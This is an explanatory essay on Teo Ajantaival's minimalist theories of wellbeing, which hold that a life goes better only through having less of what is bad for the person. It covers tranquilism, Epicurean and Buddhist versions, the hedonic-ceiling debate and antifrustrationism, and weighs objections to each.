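# Teo Ajantaival's minimalist views of individual wellbeing

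## What is a minimalist view of wellbeing?

In philosophy, wellbeing is what is good for a person in itself, as opposed to what is useful to her or good for others. Illbeing is what is bad for her in itself. On a minimalist view, wellbeing consists only in the absence or reduction of illbeing, so a life goes better for the person living it only by containing less of what is bad for her. Similar ideas go back to the Buddhist and Epicurean traditions, but the label is recent and comes from Teo Ajantaival, a writer on ethics trained in psychology. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival, 2023) surveys these views and gives reasons to take them seriously.

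### The question and the usual answers

Wealth is the stock example of something useful that is not part of wellbeing, since people want money for what it brings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, donating to charity may be morally admirable, but whether it benefits the donor is an open question. A theory of wellbeing has to identify what is good for a person in itself and explain why. It does not have to settle whether wellbeing is the only thing of value or whether anyone ought to maximise it, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) treats these questions separately. A minimalist view of wellbeing is therefore not a moral theory, though a moral theory may include one.

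Most introductions follow Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. According to hedonism, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, in a broad sense of both words. Preference theories, often called desire theories, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, even if she never feels satisfied or finds out. Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship or health, benefit a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

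Many people give up hedonism because of Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974), an imaginary device that would give a person any experiences she liked while she believed them to be real. Most people would hesitate to plug in for life. Someone who wants to write a great novel, for example, does not want a convincing illusion of having written one. Minimalists also disagree about whether anything outside experience can affect wellbeing.

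### "Good minus bad" and "minus bad"

Ajantaival thinks the three families share a form, though they disagree about what benefits people. Each calculates wellbeing as goods minus bads, and he calls them "good minus bad" views. He argues that they all rely on the offsetting premise that enough independent goods can always make up for any bads, at least within one life. An independent good would make a life better for its subject even if it removed or prevented nothing bad. Hedonists consider pleasure an independent good, but on minimalist views there are no independent goods.

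Let *G* be the total of independent goods in a person's life, *B* the total of independent bads, and *W* her wellbeing, all measured on one scale. *G* and *B* are never negative.

Good minus bad: *W* = *G* − *B*

Minimalist: *W* = −*B*

The two formulas agree when only the bads in a life change, but differ when someone adds goods without reducing the bads. A life with ten units of bads and no goods has a *W* of −10 on both formulas, and reducing the bads to four raises *W* to −4 on both. If the bads instead stay at ten and the life gains thirty units of goods that relieve none of them, *W* rises to 20 on the first formula but stays at −10 on the second. The highest value on the minimalist scale is zero, which represents a life with nothing bad in it. On this view, that is the best a life can be for its subject, not a midpoint between good and bad.

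A minimalist doesn't need the minus sign, or any numbers. She can say that one life is better for a person than another if and only if it contains less illbeing. She also doesn't have to simply add up bads, as the formula suggests, since she may hold that preventing the worst suffering takes priority over preventing any amount of mild discomfort.

Subtraction and the offsetting premise are not quite the same. Suppose a hedonist counts each unit of pain as *k* times as weighty as a unit of pleasure, so that *W* = *G* − *kB*. For any finite *k*, enough pleasure still outweighs the pain, so the premise holds. It fails if *G* has an upper limit, or if some bads take strict priority over every good, but both of those positions keep independent goods. Ajantaival lists other views that reject the premise without being minimalist, including the view that pleasure is good in itself but cannot compensate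 for suffering. So doubting that any amount of bliss could make up for torture gives a reader a reason to reject the offsetting premise, but not yet a reason to deny that bliss is good.

The premise also probably doesn't apply equally to all three families. Ajantaival writes that hedonism "typically" subtracts pain from pleasure, but only that the other two "might" be set out in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes preference theories as theories about fulfilled desires and objective list theories as lists of goods, without stating a rule for deducting the bads. The premise fits classical hedonism closely, but for the other two families it is one common way of completing the theory.

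### Trade-offs and relational value

Minimalists reject independent goods but still accept trade-offs. People go to the dentist, even though it hurts, because an untreated tooth would hurt more. If the pain of treatment counts as −3 and the pain of neglect as −40, the minimalist chooses treatment. Ajantaival calls this "negative outweighing" and gives the example of triage, where severe suffering takes priority over minor pains. Minimalists and their opponents both accept negative outweighing.

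Hedonists and minimalists disagree about whether it can be worth accepting something bad for the sake of something that relieves nothing. Imagine a woman who queues for an hour in the rain to hear a concert. A hedonist can say that her enjoyment made the hour worth it. A minimalist would say it was worth it if the concert lifted a week of gloom or spared her a long regret at having missed it. But if she would have been perfectly content at home, the minimalist would say that queuing made her life slightly worse. Many readers will find this verdict odd. It would seldom apply, though, if Ajantaival is right that people rarely, if ever, reach a completely undisturbed state while awake.

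In *Minimalist Axiologies*, which collects this essay with five others, Ajantaival (2024) says that on a minimalist view, an apparent conflict between goods and bads changes from a question of value into an empirical one about how far the supposed goods reduce the bads. This is true of only part of the conflict. How much one kind of bad matters against another is still a question of value, and a minimalist who recognises several kinds has to weigh them against each other as much as anyone does.

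When music or friendship is valuable because it prevents or reduces bads, most philosophers would call that value instrumental. Ajantaival prefers "relational value", which he explicitly uses to mean the same thing, because he objects to the associations of "instrumental". The word suggests a tool that someone uses, but a thing can prevent suffering without anyone using it or noticing. It also suggests a lesser kind of value that can always be overridden by the real kind, although preventing a great harm matters as much as the harm does. And people can more or less see what a hammer is good for, while the benefits of a norm such as nonviolence are indirect and hard to trace. He offers the new wording as an experiment in framing, and in everyday life he is content for people to treat autonomy, health and friendship as simply valuable until they conflict.

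Relational value is broader than wellbeing, however, because it includes effects on anyone. Painful training that makes someone a good nurse may have great relational value because it benefits her patients, but it improves her own wellbeing only if it reduces what is bad for her.

Ajantaival uses "minimalist" for views that earlier writers called "purely negative" or "purely suffering-focused". The word sums up the idea these views share, "the less this, the better". It also suggests economy, since many of them need only one kind of bad, while a good-minus-bad view needs at least one good and one bad. He decided against "minimizing" because it sounded too closely tied to consequentialism, the doctrine that outcomes alone make acts right or wrong, and a person can be a minimalist about wellbeing without accepting that doctrine.

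### Experientialist and extra-experientialist views

Ajantaival divides minimalist views into two kinds, according to what can be bad for a person. Experientialist views hold that only a person's experiences directly affect her wellbeing, while extra-experientialist views hold that things outside her experience can directly affect it too. The table lists the views he discusses and the people whose versions he draws on.

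| Group | View | What is bad for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Experientialist | Buddhist minimalism (Daniel Breyer's reading of the Pāli tradition) | *dukkha*, roughly suffering or dissatisfaction |
| Experientialist | Epicurean minimalism | pain and disturbance |
| Experientialist | Contraction-based minimalism (Roger Thisdell, a meditator) | "contraction", an unpleasant tension in experience |
| Experientialist | Tranquilism (Lukas Gloor) | craving for one's experience to change |
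| Extra-experientialist | Antifrustrationism (Christoph Fehige, a philosopher) | frustrated preferences |
| Extra-experientialist | Conditional-interest views (Johann Frick, a philosopher) | thwarted interests |
| Extra-experientialist | Objective list minimalism (Magnus Vinding, Ajantaival's editor) | conditions such as ignorance or lack of autonomy |

This division cuts across Parfit's. Antifrustrationism is recognisably a preference theory, and Epicurean minimalism a form of hedonism, except that neither counts anything as a positive good. Tranquilism is harder to place in Parfit's scheme. It concerns a kind of wanting, which would put it near the preference theories, but the wanting has to be felt, so Ajantaival counts it as experientialist. He admits that the division is also a little rough for objective list views. Such a list could consist entirely of kinds of experience, but he classes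 these views as extra-experientialist because the ones he examines include other things.

Ajantaival points out that a person may combine these views, holding for instance that suffering, frustrated preferences, thwarted interests and bad objective conditions each make a life worse in their own right. In the notation above, *B* then has four terms instead of one. The combination accommodates ordinary intuitions better than any single view does, but it is less economical, because a minimalist with four independent bads has more basic values to weigh than a classical hedonist with one good and one bad.

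### The essay and its author

Ajantaival says on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, that he has bachelor's and master's degrees in psychology, with minors including mathematics, cognitive science and analytic philosophy. He wrote the essay as part of his work for the nonprofit Center for Reducing Suffering and posted it on the forum on 15 July 2023. It was the fifth of six essays on related themes that he posted between May 2021 and November 2023. He later revised it and put it first in the book, which he announced on 19 July 2024.

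Ajantaival seems to have left the Center for Reducing Suffering since. His profile uses the past tense, "worked on suffering-focused ethics", and the Center's *Team* page did not list him in July 2026, although the page for his *Minimalist Axiologies Series* still introduces him as a researcher there. The most recent post on his profile, from March 2025, is not about wellbeing. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) is about preventing futures with vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. The 2024 revision therefore appears to be his latest statement on wellbeing.

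In the essay, Ajantaival wants to convey how diverse minimalist views are and why they might appeal, not to survey them exhaustively. In the preface to the book, he adds that he offers no new theory and is defending minimalist views as a group more than any one of them. He mentions in passing that he is a consequentialist who cares about wellbeing, locates it in experience, and gives priority to preventing unbearable suffering, but many of the views he presents include none of these commitments.

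The essay is a survey by an advocate of minimalism. It gives reasons, under seven headings, to doubt the offsetting premise, but no comparable list of objections to minimalism. These reasons do not all support the same minimalist views. One is that many people who examine their experience find no positive opposite of suffering there. If they are right, that supports experientialist views, but it does not show that a satisfied preference or a piece of knowledge cannot be good in its own right.

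Ajantaival also complains that four introductions to the subject leave out minimalist views, including those by the Happier Lives Institute and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He is right about both. The Happier Lives Institute presents the three standard families of views and nothing resembling a minimalist version of any of them. He cited the 2021 edition of the Stanford entry, but the current one, which refers to work from 2025, presents the same three families and also leaves out minimalist versions. The entry does note that philosophers have written mostly about goods and have lately taken more interest in bads. It also mentions David Benatar's thesis that existence always has overall negative value for the one who exists. But that thesis is about how lives turn out, and someone could accept it while believing in independent goods.

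How serious the omission is depends partly on what an introduction is for. Parfit's scheme sorts theories by the kind of thing that benefits people, and most minimalist views could fit into it as variants of familiar theories. But a student who learns hedonism as "the balance of pleasure over pain" will not guess that a minimalist variant exists. Textbook writers have some excuse, since Ajantaival cites few defenses of these views from the past two centuries: Schopenhauer, a 1998 book chapter by Fehige, an article by Breyer on Buddhist ethics, a master's-level dissertation on Epicureanism and part of a 2021 article by Simon Knutsson.

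## Can wellbeing consist in freedom from craving or disturbance?

Tranquilism has the most exact definition of the views that locate what is bad for a person in her experience. Lukas Gloor presented it in *Tranquilism* (2017), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit that works on reducing future suffering. He and Adriano Mannino had developed some of the ideas between 2011 and 2014 while puzzling over population ethics, and later found more elaborate versions in Buddhism.

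### Tranquilism

The theory evaluates single moments of experience. A moment is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving, meaning a consciously felt need to change something about her current experience. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. As on other minimalist scales, nothing ranks above the untroubled state, so ecstasy, deep meditation and absorption in a video game all rank at the top if they are free of craving, however different they feel.

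Gloor still gives pleasure a large role. Most waking moments contain something slightly bothersome, such as a tight shoe or a worry, and strong pleasure pushes it out of awareness. On an experientialist view, a disturbance no longer exists once nobody feels it. So pleasure is very useful, but a person who is already content loses nothing without it.

Cravings arise in two ways. Sometimes a person's attention goes to an experience she isn't having, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette. At other times it goes to something unwanted in her current experience, such as an uncomfortable shoe or, at the extreme, suffering so bad that she wants the whole experience to stop, whatever it takes. In both cases the need itself is bad, regardless of what it is for. Gloor imagines being at work and longing for the beach until an enjoyable conversation with a colleague drives the thought away. Nothing is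 then wrong with his experience, even though he never gets to the beach.

A preference is a standing attitude that a person keeps even in dreamless sleep, and she may not know whether it is satisfied. A craving, by contrast, exists only while she feels it, and it is never satisfied, because it consists in not accepting the present moment as it is. Gloor also distinguishes cravings from reflection-based desires, which are conscious but come from thinking about one's goals. A student can want a degree in this way without any visceral need for one. People can find it hard to tell which of the two they have. Someone may believe that he drinks at a bar only to get the courage to approach strangers, but if he drinks so much that he ruins his chances, courage was probably not his real reason.

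Tranquilism implies that pain isn't bad for someone who has no craving for it to end. People with pain asymbolia, a rare neurological condition, may have no such craving, since they report that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. Gloor thinks that readers who agree that their pain isn't bad for them have some reason to accept tranquilism. But many hedonists can agree too, because they use "pain" for unpleasant experience in general and can say that a sensation that doesn't bother anyone isn't unpleasant. Asymbolia suggests that the raw sensation isn't what makes pain bad, but it doesn't show whether craving or unpleasantness does.

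In Gloor's main example, someone is lying half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning when she learns that the most intense pleasure of her life is available nearby. She would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it. The pleasure would last two hours, and afterwards she would go back to sleep and remember nothing. A hedonist who adds up pleasures and pains would tell her to go. Gloor thinks she might go because she has a goal of experiencing a lot of pleasure, or because imagining it gives her a craving. If neither is true, he finds it perfectly acceptable for her to stay. His theory supports the stronger conclusion that staying is slightly better for her, as far as her experience goes, because the walk probably involves some craving for warmth and the bed involves none.

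The bed example shows that a contented person need not feel drawn to pleasure, but the pleasure could still be good for her. Suppose she could instead get up and take a tablet that would prevent a migraine the next day. She may not feel drawn to the tablet either, yet a tranquilist would say she is better off taking it, because the migraine would bring strong cravings. The tranquilist treats the two cases differently because he already believes that missing a pleasure is harmless if nobody feels the lack. The example illustrates that belief but gives little independent evidence for it.

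### Buddhist, Epicurean and contraction-based versions

In *The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology*, Breyer (2015) argues that the Pāli Buddhist tradition recognises only one intrinsic good, the cessation of suffering. The word for suffering, *dukkha*, covers more than its English translation. In *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, Harris (2014) explains that it is traditionally divided into three kinds. Explicit suffering includes stubbed toes and embarrassment. The suffering of change affects pleasures, because they end. Conditioned suffering affects every experience, even neutral ones, in a mind governed by ignorance and craving.

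Harris doubts that early Indian Buddhists held any one theory of wellbeing. Their texts don't clearly separate what is good in itself from what is useful, and he thinks each of the three standard theories could be modified to fit them. Some passages suggest that pleasure would be worth having if it lasted. In Aśvaghoṣa's poem about the Buddha's life, the young prince turns away from a roomful of courtesans, but says he would enjoy such things if there were no old age, disease or death. Other passages are closer to minimalism. One compares people who pursue sensual pleasure to a leper who gets some enjoyment from scratching and burning his sores, and Harris reads this enjoyment as itself a kind of suffering.

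According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), Epicurus thought that happiness results from the absence of physical pain and mental disturbance. The minimalist version that Ajantaival describes distinguishes two kinds of pleasure. Kinetic pleasure is the active removal of a pain or lack, like drinking when thirsty. Static pleasure is the state in which there is nothing left to remove, and no pleasure is higher. Sherman's *Epicureanism* (2017), a dissertation on which Ajantaival draws, argues that pleasure can vary beyond this point but cannot increase. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) goes further and defends an idea, inspired by Epicureanism, that kinetic pleasures have no value or even negative value. Epicurus himself may not have meant this, since some scholars think he counted any painless perception as static pleasure, including an ordinary pleasant taste.

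Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher, says in a conversation with Knutsson (2023) that, from his own observation, every experience contains some "contraction", which always goes together with unpleasantness. Deep meditation weakens this contraction, but it disappears completely only in what meditators call cessation, when experience itself stops. He thinks "pleasure" is a label people apply after a pressure has built up and gone. Unlike Thisdell, Gloor thinks some conscious moments, though rare, contain nothing bothersome.

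These views differ most over whether unpleasantness is bad regardless of the person's attitude to it. Thisdell treats unpleasantness as a quality of the experience itself. Gloor holds that no experience is desirable or undesirable in itself, and that the bad thing is the person's felt non-acceptance of it. If a meditator learns to accept her backache completely, a tranquilist would say that the ache is no longer bad for her, but on Thisdell's view acceptance helps only if it makes the ache less unpleasant. In the Buddhist sources that Harris discusses, an awakened person has no cravings but can still feel pain, as the Buddha did from a splinter in his toe. These sources count such pain as explicit suffering, whereas tranquilism implies that it wasn't bad for him.

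### Inside and outside evaluation

Many people prefer pizza to potatoes because they enjoy it more, and a hedonist would say that the pizza eater has the better experience. Gloor replies that this ranking comes from someone outside the experience, who compares the two meals and may start to crave one of them. A person absorbed in her potatoes makes no such comparison. If she feels no need for anything about the meal to be different, the meal is flawless from her perspective. Pizza might have given her more pleasure, but Gloor thinks this matters no more than how many endorphins her brain released.

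Gloor compares this with a familiar objection to John Stuart Mill, who thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Critics reply that the fool doesn't notice anything missing. He thinks the same reasoning supports treating all contented moments as equally good.

But the two cases differ because the fool's ignorance of philosophy doesn't affect how he feels, whereas pleasure is part of how a meal feels. A hedonist can therefore evaluate both meals from the inside and still find more pleasure in the pizza. Feeling that nothing about this moment needs to change is also different from judging that no moment could be better. The second is a comparison, which nobody makes while absorbed in eating potatoes. Someone can find nothing wrong with one song and still enjoy another more. The inside view gives a good reason not to call the potato eater deprived, but it doesn't show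 that no other meal could have been better for her.

### Is pleasure a positive counterpart to suffering?

Hedonists also appeal to introspection. Gloor quotes Neil Sinhababu, who thinks people can recognise pleasure's goodness by introspection, much as they recognise the brightness of lemon yellow. Tännsjö (2007), in *Narrow Hedonism*, describes pleasure in terms of a person's "hedonic level", which is how her whole experience feels to her at a time. Some pleasures seem to lift a person above a level that was already fine. Knutsson (2022) takes an example from Tim O'Keefe's introduction to Epicureanism, in which someone who is warm, full and hydrated is enjoying that state when somebody offers him a chocolate bon-bon. It tastes delicious, and he seems to feel better than before.

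Ajantaival's case against positive pleasure comes largely from Magnus Vinding and Knutsson. In *A phenomenological argument against a positive counterpart to suffering*, Vinding (2022) accepts that people feel joy, gratitude and ecstasy, sometimes intensely, but denies that any of these feelings is the opposite of suffering, on the other side of a neutral midpoint. He argues that the experience of red has no opposite and that nothing is quieter than silence. When he introspects, he finds nothing "anti-suffering" in joy, and he encourages readers to check their own experience.

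Even if he is right about this, joy could still be good. Objective list theorists think that knowledge is good for people, and their view doesn't require it to be the opposite of pain. Vinding discusses a similar worry that, if joy and suffering aren't opposites, we could just as well start by assuming that joy is worth creating. One of his answers is that the presence of suffering is a problem while the absence of joy is not, but a hedonist denies this. Another is that suffering feels bad in itself, whereas joy, on closer inspection, doesn't feel good in itself, but Sinhababu reports a different experience.

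It is unclear whose report to trust. Thisdell has far more practice at introspection than most people. He says that people who pay attention while eating a supposedly pleasurable Dorito can't find any good in it. He also told Knutsson that no experience he has had, including on the powerful drug 5-MeO-DMT, felt better than his closest approach to undisturbedness. But to explain why people might overlook their own disturbances, Knutsson cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks that theories and expectations badly distort reports of experience. This concern applies to meditators too, especially if they learned to introspect in a tradition that teaches that ordinary experience is unsatisfactory.

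Ajantaival next argues that people mistake relief for a positive state. A man walks home tired and a little bored, without noticing that he feels bad. Then he sees a sunset and feels wonderful. He thinks the sunset has lifted him above zero, when it may only have brought him closer to it. Vinding adds that people are so used to positive and negative numbers that they expect feelings to come in both kinds.

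There is some evidence that ordinary moments are worse than people assume. Metzinger (2017), in *Suffering*, describes an exercise in which a vibrating signal interrupted participants during the week, and each time they had to decide whether they would take the moment just before it into a life after death. On average they chose about 31 per cent of the moments, which surprised many of them. But participants can reject a moment because it was dull, and a hedonist would expect many dull moments. The relief argument explains how people could come to believe in positive pleasure if there were none, but it doesn't show that there is none.

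Finally, Knutsson defends the idea of a hedonic ceiling, the claim that no experience feels better than one free from every disturbance. His list of disturbances has over a hundred entries, including nausea, boredom, effort and feeling like an impostor. To refute him, someone would have to find an undisturbed experience and another that feels better, which is difficult. If the first is something ordinary like staring at a white wall, it probably contains disturbances that the person hasn't noticed. The man with the bon-bon, for example, may have been warm and full but also slightly restless. If the first is a rare meditative state, few people can compare it with anything.

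Schwitzgebel suggested a more difficult case. Two experiences contain the same single disturbance, but one also includes the taste of a pleasant dessert. That one seems to feel better, and it still seems to if we remove the disturbance from both. Knutsson replies that desserts normally make people feel better by reducing boredom, gloom or want. If the taste reduces nothing, he thinks, it plausibly doesn't make the experience feel any better. This is consistent, but he could attribute the improvement from any pleasure to a disturbance that the person overlooked. It is therefore hard to see what experience could count against the claim that nothing feels better than an undisturbed state. Knutsson claims only that the question is open, which seems right, but a minimalist would need more than that to deny that pleasure is an independent good.

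Gloor's view doesn't require a limit on how good experiences can feel. Knutsson says explicitly that his claim is about how experiences feel, not about their value. A tranquilist can accept that ecstasy is more pleasurable than calm and still deny that it is better for the person.

Affective science, the study of emotion and feeling, poses problems for both the idea of a single scale from misery to bliss and the relief theory. Vinding cites a 2001 review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who found some evidence that pleasant and unpleasant emotions are somewhat independent. He also cites the philosopher Adam Shriver, who concludes from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are not two ends of a single scale. If pleasure were only a drop in displeasure, as the relief theory holds, the two should be closely linked.

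Neuroscientists also distinguish liking something from wanting it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine left in certain brain regions stopped feeding themselves but still responded to sweet tastes with the usual mouth movements. If those movements reflect enjoyment, liking doesn't depend on wanting, which fits the hedonist's idea that some pleasure is independent of craving. But a rat that doesn't feed itself may be hungry, so the sweetness could still bring relief. Michel Cabanac's experiments on people, published in 1971, support the relief theory a little more. His subjects found sweet solutions pleasant at first but unpleasant once they had swallowed enough sugar, so how much people like a taste depends partly on bodily need. Neither result shows whether liking something can make a person better off than being untroubled, and it is hard to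 think of an experiment that would.

### Peak experiences, depression and anticipation

Holding one's newborn child, or being reunited with the love of one's life, seems far better than mere contentment. Gloor replies that much of the appeal comes from what these events mean in a person's life. A reunion based on fake memories and trickery would be much less appealing. The intense pleasure would remain, but comparing it with contentment would be like comparing pizza with potatoes. This explains part of the intuition, but many people would still rank the intense pleasure higher, and the meaning must have some value. Gloor suggests that achieving one's goals might be valuable in itself, which he leaves outside the scope of his essay. If it is also good in itself for the person who achieves them, then her wellbeing includes an independent good, and tranquilism covers only the part of her wellbeing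 that consists in experience.

Some depressed people feel that no change could make a difference and have no drive to change anything, so they seem to be in a terrible state without craving. Gloor distinguishes the drive to act from the felt need for things to be different, and says that a depressed person lacks the first but has the second. That is plausible in many cases, since someone who can't get out of bed may desperately wish to feel better. But he also argues that without this need, people wouldn't call the feeling bad or depressed. He seems to infer the craving from the badness, which is circular if craving is supposed to explain why the state is bad. If some people feel awful but are too numb even to wish for relief, tranquilism gets their case wrong. Thisdell's view avoids this problem because it treats awfulness as a quality of the experience.

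Anticipation looks like a craving that feels good. Someone planning a holiday enjoys thinking about something she doesn't have. Gloor answers that she feels no need to change her current experience, because imagining the holiday already makes her feel good. This is a fair reply given his definition of craving. But her excitement also looks like a pleasure that doesn't relieve anything, so a hedonist can use it as an example alongside the bon-bon. Gloor accepts that a person could be moved entirely by anticipation. He attributes this to optimism about achieving her goals, and says that suffering drives people only when they short-sightedly seek gratification.

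A hedonist might also say that happiness is the opposite of craving, a felt wish for the present experience to continue. Gloor replies that happiness doesn't always involve such a wish, since people rarely fight off sleep to prolong the contentment that sleeping pills bring. Some pleasures may involve one, but he says it would still be an open question whether creating a satisfied craving is worth more than preventing a craving from arising.

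### How much Gloor claims

Gloor claims only a limited scope for tranquilism. It evaluates moments, so it doesn't imply that a life spent in a state of flow playing video games is good. It isn't a complete morality, and he thinks it can be combined with views that goals and preferences also matter. He suspects that people who often feel euphoric anticipation, or who rarely have strong cravings, may find the theory less appealing. He says some of the disagreement with hedonists may come from different interpretations of the same mental facts.

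This last concession matters most. Gloor is a moral anti-realist, and he thinks that someone who decides on reflection to value pleasure for its own sake makes no mistake, though he is talking about her goals, not her wellbeing. But if introspection differs from person to person, a tranquilist has to say either that people who find pleasure good in itself are misreading their experience or that what is good for people varies, and the essay doesn't settle which.

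Gloor's later work doesn't seem to change the theory. Ajantaival still relies on Gloor's 2017 text for tranquilism in the 2024 version of his essay. The more recent piece by Gloor that he cites, *Population Ethics Without Axiology* (2022), belongs to a different discussion, about the interests people have if they come to exist.

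## Can wellbeing consist in the absence of frustrated preferences or other bads?

If a woman's friends mock her behind her back and she never finds out or feels any effect, an experientialist has to say this isn't bad for her. Readers who disagree can still be minimalists if they count something other than experience as bad, and the simplest candidate is a frustrated preference.

### Fehige's antifrustrationism

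Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, asks how good or bad a world is if this depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated. This requires comparing having a satisfied preference with not having the preference at all. He argues that the two are equally good, other things being equal, and calls this view antifrustrationism. Antifrustrationism is a claim about worlds, but for Fehige it is closely connected to wellbeing. In *Preferences*, the collection in which the paper appeared, Fehige and Wessels (1998) state their belief that "morality is all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences".

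*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) quotes Fehige's best-known example. Someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Fehige asks whether this does Kate a favour and expects readers to say no.

Suppose Kate's new preference has a strength of 10. An ordinary preference theory and antifrustrationism then score the possible outcomes as follows.

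| Theory | Preference satisfied | No preference | Preference frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference theory | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The pill takes Kate from 0 to +10 on the ordinary theory, but leaves her at 0 on antifrustrationism. If the paint might wash off and leave her wish frustrated, taking the pill is still better on the ordinary theory as long as the chance of that is below one half. An antifrustrationist would say that the pill can only harm her, unless it also helps with something she already cares about.

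In a passage Ajantaival quotes, Fehige says that people need not be aware of their preferences, and that what counts is the attitude they would have towards something if they fully represented it to themselves. A man who has never heard of the plan to build a road over his parents' grave may therefore already have a frustrated preference about it. A tranquilist would say that the plan is not bad for him until he feels a craving.

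Peter Singer expressed a similar idea in 1980. He compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a "moral ledger"; satisfying the preference merely cancels the debit. Likewise, someone who repays a loan is better off than when she owed the money, but no richer than if she had never borrowed. Singer used the image again in the 2011 edition of *Practical Ethics*, but later gave up preference theories. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defend hedonism.

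The two theories disagree less often than the table suggests. Let *P* be the total strength of a person's preferences and *F* the strength of the frustrated ones.

Ordinary preference theory: *W* = (*P* − *F*) − *F* = *P* − 2*F*

Antifrustrationism: *W* = −*F*

As long as a person's preferences stay the same, *P* is constant and both theories rank her options in the same order. This also holds under uncertainty if she compares options by their expected wellbeing. The rankings can differ only when an option changes which preferences she has, so cases like Kate's are important.

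### Making satisfied desires

Dietz takes up a distinction Brian Barry drew in 1989. On the "proactive" view, a person benefits from acquiring new desires that are then satisfied. On the "reactive" view, she benefits only from the satisfaction of desires she already has.

Kate's pill supports the reactive view, and so does an older example of Parfit's. Someone injects a woman with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. It is hard to believe that years of this would benefit her. Changing one's desires to fit the world also looks like cheating, much as it would be cheating to change the world to make one's beliefs true.

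But other cases support the proactive view. Chris Heathwood, a leading defender of desire theories, points out that introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish she will come to love seems to benefit her. A person who cares about hardly anything also seems to be missing something, even if none of her few desires is frustrated.

Fehige's broad notion of a preference gives him a possible answer to Heathwood. If the friend would have wanted the hobby once she fully represented it, then in his sense she already had the preference, and being introduced to the hobby takes her from −10 to 0. Kate would presumably have been indifferent to the red tree however vividly she imagined it, so her case is different. But this answer implies that everyone has an enormous number of frustrated preferences, one for every pursuit they would have loved but never came across.

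Dietz adds a difficulty for the reactive view. Suppose someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not benefit her, but once she has the desire, getting the book surely does. A bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming and orders the book in advance also seems to benefit her. So satisfying a newly created desire apparently has to count as a benefit, even though creating the desire and satisfying it, taken together, did not benefit her.

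Antifrustrationism explains both judgments, since the hypnosis creates a debit and the book cancels it. Dietz still rejects antifrustrationism because he finds it radically pessimistic and thinks it misses the spirit of the reactive view, which was supposed to be about giving people what they want. On antifrustrationism, he argues, wellbeing consists in avoiding one objectively bad state, frustration, whether or not the person cares about avoiding it.

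His second reason is somewhat persuasive because a person can avoid frustration by losing the desire. Dietz describes an athlete who has Olympic ambitions but can expect only mixed success. A pill would replace those ambitions with a desire to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily satisfy. Antifrustrationism seems to imply that he should take the pill, since it would prevent frustration as effectively as winning a medal.

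She can reply that the athlete probably also has a preference against such tampering. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* makes a similar point in favour of views that are neutral about creating satisfied preferences. Suppose a woman's only preference, with a strength of 10, is to keep her present attachments, and someone replaces them against her will with three new ones of the same strength, all satisfied. If her original preference still counts as frustrated, her wellbeing on the ordinary theory rises from 10 to 20 (30 − 10), so the manipulation was good for her. On antifrustrationism it falls from 0 to −10, and no number of new satisfactions can make up for the loss. But this depends on counting a preference that she no longer has. If the preference lapses when it is erased, she scores 0 before and after, and antifrustrationism implies that the manipulation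 did not harm her.

Dietz tries several other ways of stating the reactive view and finds serious problems with each. Excluding desires with the wrong kind of cause implies that the hypnotised woman gains nothing from the book. Excluding future desires makes it hard to explain why saving for old age benefits a young person who doesn't yet care about it. The most promising version excludes a desire only from the perspective of whoever can decide whether it comes to exist, but then the same life can go well from one person's perspective and badly from another's. He concludes that the reactive view is attractive but hard to formulate without significant problems. Antifrustrationism is at least simple and consistent, so a reader who is sure that Kate gains nothing has some reason to tolerate its other implications.

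### Attraction and aversion

Both theories in the table treat a desire as a single attitude. The philosopher Pallies instead distinguishes attraction from aversion. Getting something a person is attracted to is good for her but going without it isn't bad, while getting something she is averse to is bad for her but avoiding it isn't good. An attraction of strength 10 therefore scores +10 if she gets the thing and 0 if she doesn't, and an aversion of the same strength scores −10 or 0. Most desires mix the two. Someone who would be delighted to find money in an old coat, but wouldn't be disappointed to find none, has something close to a pure attraction. Someone who wants to keep all her fingers mostly has an aversion to losing one.

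This rival is awkward for antifrustrationists because it explains why their view seems right about some desires. On this account, they are right about the fingers but wrong to generalise to the coat. To answer it, they would have to show that attractions contribute nothing to wellbeing, or that every attraction contains a hidden aversion to going without. But the rival also has a problem, since it implies that the pill benefits Kate if it makes her attracted to the red tree. In a December 2025 paper, Pallies moved to a view on which the things people take pleasure or displeasure in are good or bad for them, which still leaves room for independent goods.

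### Deriving antifrustrationism from permissible choices

Michael St. Jules, who has also defended conditional interests, offers an argument for antifrustrationism that doesn't depend on intuitions about pills. He compares three options that are otherwise identical:

- A: a person has a certain preference and gets all of what she wants.
- B: she has that preference but gets only part of what she wants, or none of it.
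- C: she never has the preference.

When all three are available, B is impermissible, because one could have chosen A and satisfied the preference. C is permissible, because a preference that never exists gives nobody a reason to create it. St. Jules then assumes that every permissible option is better than every impermissible one, so C is better than B. He also assumes that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It follows that C is better than B even when A is impossible, so having no preference is always better than having one that isn't fully satisfied. Since A and C are both permissible and there is no reason to prefer one to the other, he ranks them equally.

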